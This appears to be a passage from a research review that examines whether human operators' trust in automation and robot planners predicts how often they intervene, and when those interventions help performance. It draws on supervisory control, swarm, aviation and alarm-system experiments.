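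The researchers then built a discrete-event simulation, which represents the work as events that queue for an operator's attention. An event occurs when a victim appears on a robot's camera. If an operator gets to it in time, she marks the victim, correctly or not; otherwise, the victim counts as missed. In pairs that split the robots, each operator has her own queue, while pairs that share the robots have a single queue. The simulation includes alerts, which can shorten the time an operator spends on an event, but has no variable for trust.

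The simulation ran 1,000 times for each of the six combinations of pair type and alert. In every combination, the simulated numbers of victims found, errors, deleted marks and missed victims were statistically indistinguishable from the real ones. Queues, service times and error rates were therefore enough to reproduce the experiment's average results.

This does not rule out an effect of trust. The researchers used the same sessions they were trying to reproduce to estimate how often victims came into each robot's view. If a distrustful operator drove a robot into a neglected room and a victim appeared on its camera, the simulation's input already includes that victim. The simulation does not model driving to search as a separate activity, and in the version they compared with the experiment, both operators work at the same speed. It can match the average pair without explaining why one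 operator found more victims than another, a difference the 2013 paper attributes to trust.

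## Does trust predict how often operators intervene?

The search-and-rescue experiment cannot show whether trust predicts intervention because participants never rated their trust in the planner. Other researchers have asked operators how much they trusted the automation and compared the ratings with logs of how often the operators used or overrode it. Operators who trust the automation more than their colleagues do tend to use it only slightly more. The link looks stronger when researchers track changes in one operator's trust during a task, but the automation's performance is usually changing at the same time.

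### The pasteurization plant

Some of the earliest evidence comes from *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (Lee and Moray, 1992), which describes an experiment on a simulated semi-automatic pasteurization plant. Operators could leave the controllers on automatic or intervene by running them manually. The plant sometimes developed faults, and Lee and Moray studied how operators' trust and control strategies changed in response. Based on those responses, they proposed a model in which the choice between manual and automatic control depends on operators' trust in the automatic controllers and their self-confidence in running the plant manually.

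Muir and Moray (1996) also used a simulated process plant and reported a high positive correlation between trust and use. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. They monitored the automation less when they trusted it more.

The apparently strong evidence that trust governs intervention comes from very few people. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, a doctoral dissertation (Patton, 2023), lists two correlations between trust and use from Muir and Moray's work, 0.71 and −0.16, each from six operators. If the 0.71 compares six people with one another, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97, which includes zero. When researchers later reran the task with untrained students, the data did not follow the original pattern, and the students used automatic control more often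 than manual.

### Trust minus self-confidence

Operators choose between automatic and manual control, so whether they intervene depends on their confidence in their own control as well as their trust in the controller. If two operators both rate their trust at 6 out of 10, trust alone predicts the same behaviour from both, even if one rates her confidence in her manual control at 4 and the other at 8. Subtracting self-confidence from trust gives +2 for the first operator, who should leave the controller on, and −2 for the second, who should take over.

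In a 1994 paper on the same kind of plant, Lee and Moray reported that operators generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and controlled the plant by hand when the reverse was true. Patton cites a 2000 study by Moray and colleagues in which the automation's reliability affected operators' trust but not their self-confidence.

Patton thought the early studies had too few participants and often changed several things at once, so she ran three larger experiments. In the first, about 150 students matched package codes and dispatched trucks on the same screen, sending each truck out within three seconds of it filling up. An optional aid told them when a truck was full, and was right 86% of the time. After trying the task with and without the aid, each student chose whether to have it on for the next block of trials, once when the code-matching was easy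 and once when it was hard.

Students who never chose the aid trusted it less than the others did, but those who chose it once trusted it about as much as those who chose it both times. The more often students chose the aid, the lower their self-confidence was. The gap between self-confidence and trust separated the three groups most clearly. Making the code-matching harder had no significant effect on whether students chose the aid. They performed worse in the hard version but were about as confident as before, which may be why they did not choose the aid more often.

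Patton collected the ratings after the choice, to avoid prompting students to think about trust while deciding. This leaves open whether trust affected the choice or the choice affected the ratings, since someone who has just turned down an aid may rate it lower to justify the decision.

In the other two experiments, participants did a harder task online. They moved a ship around a screen and had to work out which of several other ships was following them and how. An aid highlighted suspicious ships. In the second experiment, with 50 people, the aid raised the share of correct answers from 26% to 43%. Trust correlated with use of the aid at 0.25, and trust minus self-confidence at 0.27. Neither correlation was significant at the 5% level, though Patton counts the second as in line with her first experiment. People who did badly without the aid were no more likely to turn it on (r = 0.007).

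In the third experiment, 86 people faced 2, 15 or 28 other ships. They turned the aid on 45% of the time with 2 ships, 78% with 15 and 83% with 28. Trust explains little of the increase between 2 and 15 ships. Among the participants who did both of those trials at the start, average trust was 3.20 with 2 ships and 3.21 with 15, while self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43. These people seem to have turned to the aid because they had become less confident that they could manage without it.

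Over the whole experiment, use correlated at 0.12 with trust, −0.28 with self-confidence and 0.32 with trust minus self-confidence. The difference predicts use much better than trust does, but most of the improvement comes from self-confidence. If the two ratings were equally spread out and uncorrelated, their difference would correlate with use at (0.12 + 0.28)/√2 ≈ 0.28, the same strength as self-confidence alone. The observed 0.32 is only slightly stronger. When Patton added the number of ships to a regression with the ratings, self-confidence still predicted use, as did the number of ships, but trust was no longer a significant predictor.

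However, Patton cites a 2019 study by Wiczorek and Meyer in which trust affected reliance but self-confidence did not. Participants in that study always had an aid and decided whether to follow its advice, whereas Patton's decided whether to have the aid at all. Operators supervising robots make both kinds of decision, since they may accept a planner's suggested route or switch the planner off for one robot.

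### Robots that change how much they do themselves

In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013), Desai and colleagues studied operators who could switch a robot between modes with more or less autonomy. They made the robot less reliable at different points in a run and collected trust ratings during and after the run. Early failures lowered trust, but the questionnaire at the end did not pick this up. Trust also lagged behind changes in the robot's reliability. Feedback on the robot's confidence changed how operators divided control between themselves and the robot, but this change did not depend on trust.

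*Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots* (Nam, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of a simulated swarm of 32 robots that moved as a flock in search of 100 hidden targets. Twenty people supervised the swarm by steering it themselves, watching a search algorithm steer it, or using a mixed arrangement in which control could pass back and forth. They rated their current trust on a slider from −10 to +10, and the system prompted them for a rating every 30 seconds.

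In the mixed arrangement, an alert appeared when the swarm had found too few targets in the last 15 seconds. If this continued, the system recommended switching between manual and automatic steering, and after a countdown it made the switch itself. Average trust was lower when participants made the switch (1.86) than when the system did (3.95), as the claim predicts.

However, the number of times a participant switched did not correlate with trust, whether measured by the average slider rating or by the questionnaire after each trial. Participants also almost never switched unless the system had recommended it. A recommendation meant that the swarm was doing badly, which could have both lowered trust and prompted the switch. Trust may therefore have no influence on switching, even though operators switched when trust was low.

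Nam and colleagues also compared trust while participants were correcting the swarm's heading with trust at all other times. They counted only short steering commands as interventions, because an earlier experiment had linked short commands to dissatisfaction with the swarm. Trust was lower during these corrections, but only by 0.3 points with manual steering and 0.6 in the mixed arrangement, on a scale spanning 20 points. The reported significance is extreme because the test treated every sixtieth of a second as a separate observation, producing more than a million data points from 20 people. The researchers defend this by citing low statistical similarity within the data, but a rating that does not change for 30 seconds is counted 1,800 times.

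The ratings may also reflect something besides trust in the robots' abilities. Trust was highest (5.09) when participants did all the steering and lowest (2.57) when the algorithm did. Participants found more targets when they steered (74 on average, against 56 for the algorithm), but Nam and colleagues think they also disliked being shut out of the decisions. An operator who takes over more often might report more trust because she feels in control, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

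### How weak the correlation is

Patton's dissertation collects 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and their dependence on automation, across a wide range of experimental tasks. The correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71, with a reported weighted mean of 0.15, which means that trust accounts for about 2% of the variance in dependence. Later chapters give the mean as 0.13 and 0.11. The plain average of the listed values is 0.145, and weighting them by number of participants gives about 0.165, so the 0.15 may be the unweighted mean. These discrepancies are too small to matter. The abstract of the published version, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), calls the average correlation "quite low" and gives no number.

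A more serious problem is that the 25 values are not independent. Four come from the same 98 people, and about half of the total weight comes from the values that the table credits to a single paper by Chien and colleagues. Experimenters may also leave out nonsignificant results. Patton says that Wiczorek and Meyer reported a significant correlation between trust and reliance but gave no figure for the correlation with compliance, which was not significant.

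The highest and lowest values both come from the pasteurization experiments, in which participants had to decide whether to take manual control. The highest, 0.71, is from Muir and Moray. The lowest, −0.23, is one of three values listed for Lee and Moray, each from 18 people; the other two are −0.18 and −0.17. Taken literally, these three values mean that people who trusted the controllers more used them less. That is hard to reconcile with Lee and Moray's own model, and Patton does not explain the negative values.

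The original figures may relate trust to time spent in manual control, in which case the minus sign is what the claim predicts and the table has recorded it as the opposite. Alternatively, the more trusting people may have happened to be more confident in their own control, and so took over more. Or the values may be due to chance, because with 18 people a correlation of −0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.60 to 0.31. Which explanation is right hardly affects the average, since reversing all three signs would raise the plain mean from 0.145 to about 0.19.

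Whether the three signs are reversed matters more for robots. Nineteen of the 25 correlations are about agreeing with an aid's advice, and only six are about using automation or leaving it off, which is closer to a supervisor taking over a robot. The simple average of those six is 0.07, or about 0.27 with the three signs reversed. The evidence across people is therefore too limited to say whether trust's correlation with this kind of behaviour is close to zero or moderate.

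Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability raised both trust and dependence, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. An engineer who improves a planner should therefore expect a larger change in operators' trust ratings than in how often they override it.

Trust seems to be more closely related to how much operators watch the automation than to how much they use it. In Patton's dissertation, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. That average is based on only three correlations, from two experiments with 41 people in all. It leaves out a study in which participants clicked to see more information, which takes more effort than a glance. Including that study weakens the average to −0.14. Still, the result makes sense for a supervisor, who can glance at a robot she distrusts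 without giving up much but has to neglect the others to drive it.

### Seventeen army aviators

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested seventeen US Army aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator did four five-minute trials on a simulator, tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications all at once, and could hand any of these tasks to automation. The automation was set to be 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators rated their general tendency to trust automation before they started, and their trust in this particular system after every trial.

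Neither rating predicted how long the aviators left the automation on, whether they turned it on unprompted, or whether they turned it on when the system suggested it (all p > 0.38). The task mattered much more. Over 68 trials, they turned on the automation unprompted for resource management in 59 and target tracking in 51, but for communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a higher workload.

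Using the automation improved task scores, which were about one point higher for each additional 10% of task time it was switched on. If trust had increased use, it would probably have raised scores too.

An experiment with 17 participants can easily miss a real effect of trust. At that size, a correlation across participants has to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.15, as in Patton's review, the experiment would miss it about nine times out of ten. The aviators' results are therefore compatible with the review, but they cannot distinguish a weak effect of trust from none. A very strong effect is unlikely, because a true correlation of 0.8 would almost certainly have produced a significant result. The aviators' trust scores also varied a good deal, so the lack of a link cannot be explained by everyone giving the same answer.

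The sample is better suited to comparing the tasks, because every aviator did all four in every trial, and a gap like the one between 59 and 24 is hard to attribute to chance. But that result covers only these four tasks on this simulator, so it does not show that task type would matter as much when operators supervise robots.

The lack of a reliability effect is also hard to interpret. Aviators used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough. Five minutes with four tasks to manage may also have been too short for anyone to notice the difference, and they do not report whether the aviators trusted the more reliable version more. The aviators also rated their trust at the end of each trial, after the behaviour that the rating was supposed to predict.

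### What comes between trust and intervention

Higher workload can make operators depend on automation more or less. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that people may depend more on automation when a task gets harder, even accepting its advice when they would have done better alone. But automation may also make more mistakes on harder problems, and if those mistakes are easy to see, people may trust and use it less. Patton found only three usable studies that varied workload and measured both trust and dependence, and their results disagreed. In one, people in the harder condition gave higher trust ratings and complied more with the aid's alerts, but relied less on the absence of alerts. In another, workload changed neither trust nor reliance, though people looked at the automated task less.

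For trust to predict intervention, an operator also needs to be free to act on it, and one looking after six robots mostly is not. In Patton's experiments, by contrast, participants could turn the aid on or off whenever the choice came up. Patton cites a 2015 review by Hoff and Bashir, who argue that trust and dependence are less closely related when people have less freedom to decide or cannot tell how much the automation is helping them.

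Switching takes effort as well. When people can choose between several levels of automation, they tend to pick one and stay with it, according to research that Patton reviews. In one study she cites, participants who had trained for seven hours changed levels more often than newcomers, in part because switching took them less thought. An operator who has lost some trust in the planner may therefore leave it on until the loss is large enough to justify the effort of taking over. Small changes in trust would then not show up in a log of interventions.

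Risk affects the decision to intervene separately from trust, so an operator's behaviour may differ between two tasks even if her average trust is the same. If a robot is carrying an empty crate, she may leave a planner she distrusts in charge to see what it does. If the robot is heading for a stairwell with a casualty on board, she may take over from a planner she trusts, because even a 1% chance of a mistake is too high.

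These influences vary between experiments, which helps explain why the correlations vary too. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reports that the link between trust ratings and behaviour can vary widely in strength, and cites work in which it grew with the novelty of the situation and the complexity of a combat system. This is consistent with operators needing trust less when they can judge the situation themselves. For example, an operator who can see that a robot's path is clear can leave the robot alone without trusting its planner.

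### Different people, and one person over time

Trust can strongly affect how often each operator intervenes even when the correlation across operators is weak. In an invented example, Ana starts the day with a trust rating of 5 and takes over a robot twice an hour. After the planner sends two robots into a dead end, her trust falls to 3 and she takes over six times an hour. Ben starts at 7 and takes over four times an hour. The same mistakes lower his trust to 5, and he then takes over eight times an hour.

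Ana and Ben each intervene more when their trust falls, by two takeovers an hour for every point lost. But on average, Ana rates her trust at 4 and takes over four times an hour, while Ben rates his at 6 and takes over six times. Someone who compared only these averages would conclude that trust makes people intervene more. Ben might be a skilled driver who likes machines, so he rates the planner generously and still thinks he can do better. People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 5 may mean the same as another's 7.

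Nam and colleagues' results may be a real case of this kind. Trust was lower at the moments when participants switched control themselves, yet participants with lower average trust did not switch more often. The low average in Patton and Wickens's review also comes from comparing different people. It implies that choosing trusting operators will do little to change how often they take over. It is much weaker evidence about whether an operator will step in more after she loses trust, which is what the claim about intervention depends on. Lee and Moray's time-series analysis is more relevant because it tracked changes in trust while people ran the plant.

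Following one person over time still does not separate the effect of trust from the effect of the robots' behaviour. The dead ends that lower Ana's trust also strand robots, so she might take control of them even if her opinion of the planner had not changed. To test whether trust itself affects how often she intervenes, an experimenter would have to change her trust while keeping the robots' behaviour the same.

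## When intervening helps the robots and when it does harm

Even if distrust makes operators intervene more often, those interventions may not improve performance. The value of an intervention depends on whether the operator would choose better than the automation at that moment, how well she times it, and how much the other robots' performance suffers while she is busy.

### Overriding at random and overriding with judgement

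In an invented example, a planner proposes 100 routes, of which 70 are good. An operator who chose every route herself would get 60 right. If she overrides 30 of the planner's routes without knowing which are bad, she discards 21 good routes and 9 bad ones, and 18 of her 30 replacements are good. With the 49 good routes she left alone, that makes 67, three fewer than if she had not intervened.

Now suppose the operator can often recognise a bad plan, and overrides half of the bad ones (15) and a tenth of the good ones (7). She keeps 63 good plans and gets 60% of her 22 replacements right, or 13.2 on average, for a total of 76.2 good plans. She is still a worse planner than the machine, but she helps because her replacements are right 60% of the time, while only 32% of the plans she rejected (7 of 22) were good.

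The gain from overriding the planner, in correct plans, is the number of plans overridden multiplied by the difference between the operator's accuracy and the planner's accuracy on those plans. Random overrides give 30 × (0.60 − 0.70) = −3, and selective ones give 22 × (0.60 − 0.32) ≈ +6.2. Overriding can therefore help even when the planner is more accurate on average.

The calculation assumes that she is right 60% of the time, whichever plans she replaces. This is generous, because a blocked door that neither she nor the planner can detect will make both their plans fail. If she is right only 40% of the time when the planner is wrong, and correspondingly more often when it is right, the total falls to 73.8.

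It also assumes that the other robots lose nothing while she works out a new route. The 22 overrides gain 6.2 good routes, or about 0.28 each. If the other robots lose more than that during an average override, she would do better to leave the planner alone. Crandall and Cummings suggest judging how well an operator divides her attention by how often she picks the robot that an ideal selection strategy would pick, though they concede that the ideal strategy may be impossible to know.

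### What the operator can add

An operator is most useful when she has information or abilities that the planner lacks. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied this with a simulated military mission in which one person supervises a few unmanned aircraft and boats. The vehicles search for moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones, dividing the tasks by a kind of auction. The operator decides which tasks belong in the plan, identifies the targets and approves any weapon launch.

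The planner in this system searches well nearby but poorly far away because it looks only four waypoints ahead. The computing needed to plan a search path grows exponentially with the path's length. An operator who notices a large unexplored corner of the map can create a search task there, and the planner then works out how to get a vehicle to it. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues) reports that human guidance improved performance by up to 50% but made no significant difference to tasks that needed fast, precise calculation.

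The same activity can help one part of a mission and harm another. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), an experiment on long, quiet missions with this simulator, found that busier operators were better at finding and destroying targets but interfered with the automation's tracking. Similarly, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere, Clare and Cummings) found that with more replanning, the system destroyed more targets but tracked them less well. Whether those operators intervened too much depends on how much tracking a target is worth compared with destroying one. Trust's effect on overall performance cannot be measured until someone sets those relative values.

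### Operators who ignored the prompts

The best-known experiment with this simulator varied how often the automation prompted the operator to review a new schedule. The planner could produce a schedule within seconds, but the experimenters limited the prompts, a lit button and a sound, to one every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The operator could then compare the new schedule with the current one and accept it, reject it or try to improve it. The operator could also request a new schedule at any time.

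Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that rapid replanning could overload operators and make the whole system perform worse. At least a third of the participants ignored the prompts to replan at set intervals. Those who replanned rapidly on their own schedule increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Operators who followed the prompts, whom the researchers called "Consenters", performed significantly better with a lower workload, according to Clare (2010) in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*.

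This is weaker evidence than it seems that leaving the automation in charge improves performance, because the experimenters set the rate of prompting but the operators chose whether to comply. People with video-game experience tended to collaborate more with the automation and also performed better, so manual speed and practice with busy screens may account for some of the Consenters' advantage. Consenting meant looking at a new schedule when prompted, and operators could still reject it. The finding is therefore more about when they reconsidered the plan than about whether they should have accepted it.

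Distrust may not explain the refusals. About 35% of participants were frustrated with the planner, and one complained that its priorities differed from the participant's, but a planner with the wrong priorities gives an operator reason to step in however she feels about it. Poor performance also went with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft in general, but these are not the same as distrust of this planner.

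In the follow-up experiment, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*) let 29 operators choose how often to be prompted, using a dial that they could set anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds or turn off. Each person did three 15-minute sessions, with the dial starting at 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions, but tended to stay near the starting value.

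Sessions that started at 30 seconds had the worst results for finding and tracking targets, and operators destroyed the most hostile targets when they started at 45 seconds. The average time between actual replans did not differ significantly between the three starting values (p = 0.466), and neither did the share of time that operators were busy (p = 0.318). The data therefore do not support the explanation that more prompts led to more replanning, more work and worse results. Something else must have lowered the scores. Perhaps the alerts interrupted people even when they did not respond, or perhaps starting at 30 seconds fixed a habit, since replanning rates then varied less between operators.

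Clare and colleagues take the lack of a difference in busy time as a sign that operators used the dial to keep their workload steady. This fits the earlier experiment, in which fixed, shorter intervals made people busier. But the dial did not raise performance overall. Its average setting did not correlate with any measure of performance, so the experiment does not support the idea that operators who ask to be consulted less often get better results.

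### Novices in the tunnel

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) separates the timing of an intervention from its quality. The researchers, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, and Monash University, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four unknown tunnels. They classified 11 participants as novices, 11 as intermediate and 5 as experienced.

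The researchers recorded the robot's behaviour in advance so that every participant watched the same runs. Each run contained a planned failure, such as the robot getting stuck in a narrow tunnel. A participant could intervene once by placing a waypoint on the map, which stopped the run. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from that point to see how much of the tunnel the robot would have explored.

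Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups, who waited until closer to the planned failure. Experienced participants said they gave the robot time to recover on its own, and one thought afterwards that it would probably have done so with a longer wait. Waiting is what one would expect of people whose trust came from knowing the robot, but the questionnaires covered confidence, satisfaction and difficulty, not trust.

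The robot explored more after interventions by intermediate and experienced participants than it did alone. After novices' interventions, it did no better than alone (p = 0.13) and sometimes did worse. Part of the reason was that experienced participants directed the robot away from where it had failed, whereas in the first tunnel novices and intermediates directed it into the narrow passage that was causing the trouble.

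In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human intervention. It made good progress until late in the run, when it chose a long, already explored tunnel over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The rest could not improve on the planner, which was otherwise doing well.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to who should intervene. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average, experienced participants at 6.8 and intermediates at 4.2, though only 19 of the 27 participants answered. Lee and Moray proposed that operators take over when their self-confidence exceeds their trust. If so, novices would take over about as readily as experienced participants with the same trust in the robot, but gain much less from doing so.

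The differences in explored area are less certain than they appear. The researchers report that intermediate and experienced participants explored more than the novices and the unaided robot (p < 0.001), but their overall test across the four groups gave only p = 0.036, which is hard to reconcile with such small p-values for individual pairs. The degrees of freedom also imply that the researchers treated each person's four runs as if they came from four different people, and that they included only one run of the unaided robot per tunnel.

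The study's design limits how far its results generalise to other supervisors. Five experienced participants are too few to characterise experts. Participants could intervene only once per run, so they could not correct a mistake or learn from one, and they may have felt that they were supposed to use that intervention. There was also only one robot, and the run ended as soon as the participant acted, so intervening took no attention away from anything else. An operator supervising six robots loses little by waiting ten more seconds to see whether one recovers, if they use that time to attend to the other five.

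### Being too busy

Trust also affects performance through the demands on the operator's attention. An operator who distrusts the planner and intervenes frequently is busier, so the other robots wait longer for her, which can lower performance even if every intervention is good. *Facilitating operator interaction with quality of surveillance multi-robot systems*, a dissertation on supervising surveillance drones, describes a known problem in which people who distrust a system intervene more, and excessive or inept intervention could worsen both workload and performance. It presents this as background rather than as a finding.

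A common rule of thumb is that performance drops when utilization, the share of time the operator is busy, goes above about 70%. Hart cites three earlier studies of supervisory control for this rule.

Robots wait much longer for help when their operator is very busy. If they ask for help at random times and each request takes her 30 seconds on average, with some taking much longer than others, the simplest queueing model gives an average wait of 30 × u / (1 − u) seconds before she starts on a request, where u is her utilization, the fraction of time she is busy. The wait is 30 seconds at 50% utilization, 70 seconds at 70%, and four and a half minutes at 90%. It rises more and more steeply, with no threshold at 70%. How much a delay matters depends on the mission. A robot that can be left alone for ten minutes would be little affected by the average wait of two minutes at 80%.

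The percentage also depends on what the researcher counts as busy. In the experiment with the dial, operators counted as busy when they created search tasks, identified targets, approved launches, answered messages or compared schedules. Watching the map did not count, so an operator who scored 60% may have had very little time to spare. By contrast, in the search-and-rescue experiment, driving robots alone kept the average operator busy at least 70% of the time, yet the operators who steered most did no worse than the middle group.

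The evidence that performance drops at the top of the workload range is better than the evidence for the exact figure. The relationship is popularly drawn as an upside-down U, with poor performance when operators have either too much or too little to do. This curve comes from the Yerkes–Dodson law of 1908, which originally related performance to arousal, not workload. Hart notes that studies had reported steep drops only at high workload, and that critics think the curve is too simple to predict performance.

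Her own experiment tested operators who had little to do, and their performance did not necessarily fall. They were bored and distracted most of the time, yet they kept themselves busy for much longer than the task required. Clare and colleagues also suspected boredom when people could not wait a full 120 seconds between replans. Some interventions may therefore come from operators who trust the automation but want something to do. Being busier is not always worse. In the dial experiment, people who had used the simulator in an earlier study were slightly busier than the others and covered slightly more ground, although neither difference quite reached significance.

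### The direction of trust's effect

In the example of the invented planner, the same change in trust can raise or lower performance. Suppose the operator's ability to recognise a bad plan stays the same, but she overrides the planner more readily when she trusts it less. With high trust she never overrides it. With moderate trust she overrides half of the bad plans and a tenth of the good ones, as before. With low trust she overrides nine in ten of the bad plans, but also half of the good ones. Her own choices are still right 60% of the time.

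| Planner's plans that are right | Result with high trust | Result with moderate trust | Result with low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 63% | 67% |
| 70% | 70% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| 95% | 95% | 92.7% | 78.7% |

Every loss of trust improves the result with the worst planner and worsens it with the best one, even though the operator is as good at recognising bad plans as before. The best planner is right 95% of the time, which leaves so few bad plans that most of the plans she overrides are good. With moderate trust, her interventions help only while the planner is right less than about 88% of the time.

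Trust matters a good deal in the middle row. Operators with moderate trust score four to six points higher than those with high or low trust, who finish about two points apart. A researcher who compared only the two extremes, or looked for a linear correlation across all three levels, would find little or no effect.

A change in the operator's trust can also have no effect on performance. If the planner is right 60% of the time, and the operator overrides it at random with choices that are also right 60% of the time, performance stays at 60% however often she intervenes. Performance also stays the same if her trust falls but she is too busy to act on it.

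The table leaves out the demands on the operator's attention. Including them would favour higher trust, because the low-trust operator overrides more than half of the plans in every row and the high-trust operator overrides none. These demands grow with the number of robots, so the level of trust that gives the best result with two robots may be too low with twenty.

Experiments that seem to disagree about trust may have used different automation. Army aviators gained from leaving the automation on, whereas among operators of rescue robots, those who steered their robots least did worst. Both results could be right, because the aviators' automation was fairly reliable and many of the rescue operators thought their planner was poor.

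## Statistical tests of trust as a mediator

Several researchers have varied the reliability of automation and tested whether trust mediated the effect on dependence, measured as how often people followed the automation. Most of them used warning systems, and their results conflict.

### Alarms that nobody could check

By 2013, most theories treated trust as the main link between a system's properties and people's responses to it. In his master's thesis at Old Dominion University, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, Chancey (2013) noted that several recent studies had failed to confirm this. Those studies had measured trust before the behaviour it was supposed to affect. He was probably referring to work by Bustamante and by Wiczorek and Manzey.

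Bustamante (2009) used structural equation models, which estimate several regressions together, to test whether trust mediated the effect of an alarm system's characteristics on people's responses. He found little evidence that it did.

In the 2010 Berlin experiment, reported in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey had 56 people run a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals, which took some mental arithmetic, while an alarm system checked a container of finished product every eight seconds. A red light indicated that the contents were faulty, and the participant could click a button to repair them. Participants could not check whether an alarm was true. They gained two points for a correct decision about a container, lost two for a wrong one, and gained one and a half for each correct order.

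Five groups used alarm systems with the same sensitivity, but the share of faulty containers differed, so 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the alarms were true. After a practice block with feedback on every mistake, participants estimated how often the alarms had been right. They then worked for two 13-minute blocks. Wiczorek and Manzey analysed only the second block, using the trust ratings participants gave just before it.

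People responded to alarms more often when more of the alarms were true, and they responded to more than nine in ten when 70% or 90% were true. Trust, however, was lowest when half the alarms were true and higher on either side. This may mean that people were rating how predictable the alarms were, since alarms that are false nine times in ten are also predictable.

Perceived reliability correlated with the response rate at 0.65 and with trust at 0.30, and trust correlated with the response rate at 0.35. In the mediation analysis, however, the response rate depended directly on perceived reliability, and trust did not mediate the relationship. The size of the indirect effect can be estimated from the three correlations. With standardized variables, path a (from perceived reliability to trust) is 0.30, and path b (from trust to the response rate, controlling for perceived reliability) is (0.35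 − 0.30 × 0.65) / (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.17. The indirect effect is therefore about 0.05 out of a total effect of 0.65.

The estimated effect is small, but with 56 participants the 95% interval for path b runs from about −0.04 to 0.38, so a moderate effect of trust is still possible. A linear regression also fits a U-shaped relationship poorly, so it may have understated how much reliability affected trust.

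Wiczorek and Manzey think that participants instead weighed the points they could gain or lose. Under their scoring, repairing a container after an alarm earns more than ignoring the alarm only if more than half the alarms are true, and people did respond to nearly all the alarms in the 70% and 90% groups. The explanation works less well for the other groups, whose members responded to about the share of alarms they believed were true. If 30% of alarms are true, responding to 30% of them earns an average of 0.32 points per alarm, while ignoring them all earns 0.8.

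An operator's estimate of how often an alarm is right is close to what many people mean by trusting it, and Lee and See count automation's performance among the things on which people base their trust. Including perceived reliability in the regression may therefore also remove much of the trust that the analysis was supposed to test. If it does, the experiment shows that a specific belief about the alarms predicts behaviour better than a general rating of trust, which counts against the rating scale more than against the theory.

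### A rating halfway through the session

Chancey's own experiment, published two years after his thesis in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2015), found some mediation. Forty-four people did a flight simulation while also responding to a signalling system. Each person worked with the system at two levels of reliability, 90% and 60% correct. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses (staying silent when something was wrong) for others. Participants rated their trust halfway through the session.

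Chancey and colleagues found that trust partially mediated the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the system, and that reliability also had a direct effect. Trust did not mediate the effect of reliability on reaction time or any effect of error type. They concluded that strong claims for trust as the main mediator deserve caution, and that other factors may predict operators' responses better.

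By the time participants rated their trust, though, they had been responding to the system for half a session. Someone already in the habit of ignoring it might rate it low for that reason and then keep ignoring it, so the rating would predict later behaviour without influencing it. A stricter test would add each person's agreement in the first half to the regression and check whether trust still predicted agreement in the second.

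### Why trust may matter for alarms and not for silence

In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2017), Chancey, Bliss and colleagues then proposed two conditions under which trust should act as a mediator. The operator must face a salient choice, meaning one she notices she has to make, and depending on the system must involve some risk.

An alarm presents such a choice because the pilot has to decide whether to turn away from flying to deal with it, and her opinion of the system can change her decision. While the system is silent, she can keep flying. She is then relying on it in the narrow sense, but she may never have decided to. The condition about risk follows from Lee and See's definition of trust, which includes vulnerability.

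Chancey's doctoral dissertation on the same experiment, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), words the second condition differently, requiring that the operator recognise a risk in *not* depending on the system. The difference matters to anyone repeating the test. A pilot who acts on a false alarm neglects her flying for nothing, so raising the penalty for that error should make people comply less. A pilot who ignores a true alarm misses a real problem, and raising the penalty for that should make people comply more.

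Eighty-eight people took part, half in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk group. Again they had a flight task and a signalling system that was right 90% or 60% of the time, and each person's system was prone either to false alarms or to misses. They rated their trust on Lee and See's three bases: performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

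Chancey and colleagues found that more false alarms made people comply less but did not change their reliance, while more misses made them rely less but did not change their compliance. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance. To test whether trust also mediated the effect of misses on reliance, they used a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit a hypothesis with an effect and one without. This is better for testing whether an effect is absent than an ordinary significance test, where a non-significant result may only mean that the sample was too small. The analysis favoured the hypothesis that trust did not mediate the effect of misses on reliance.

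Chancey and colleagues reject the idea that operators have two separate kinds of trust, one in the signals and one in the silence, which other researchers had proposed to explain the split between compliance and reliance. They argue that a separate trust in the silence should have mediated the effect of misses on reliance, and it did not.

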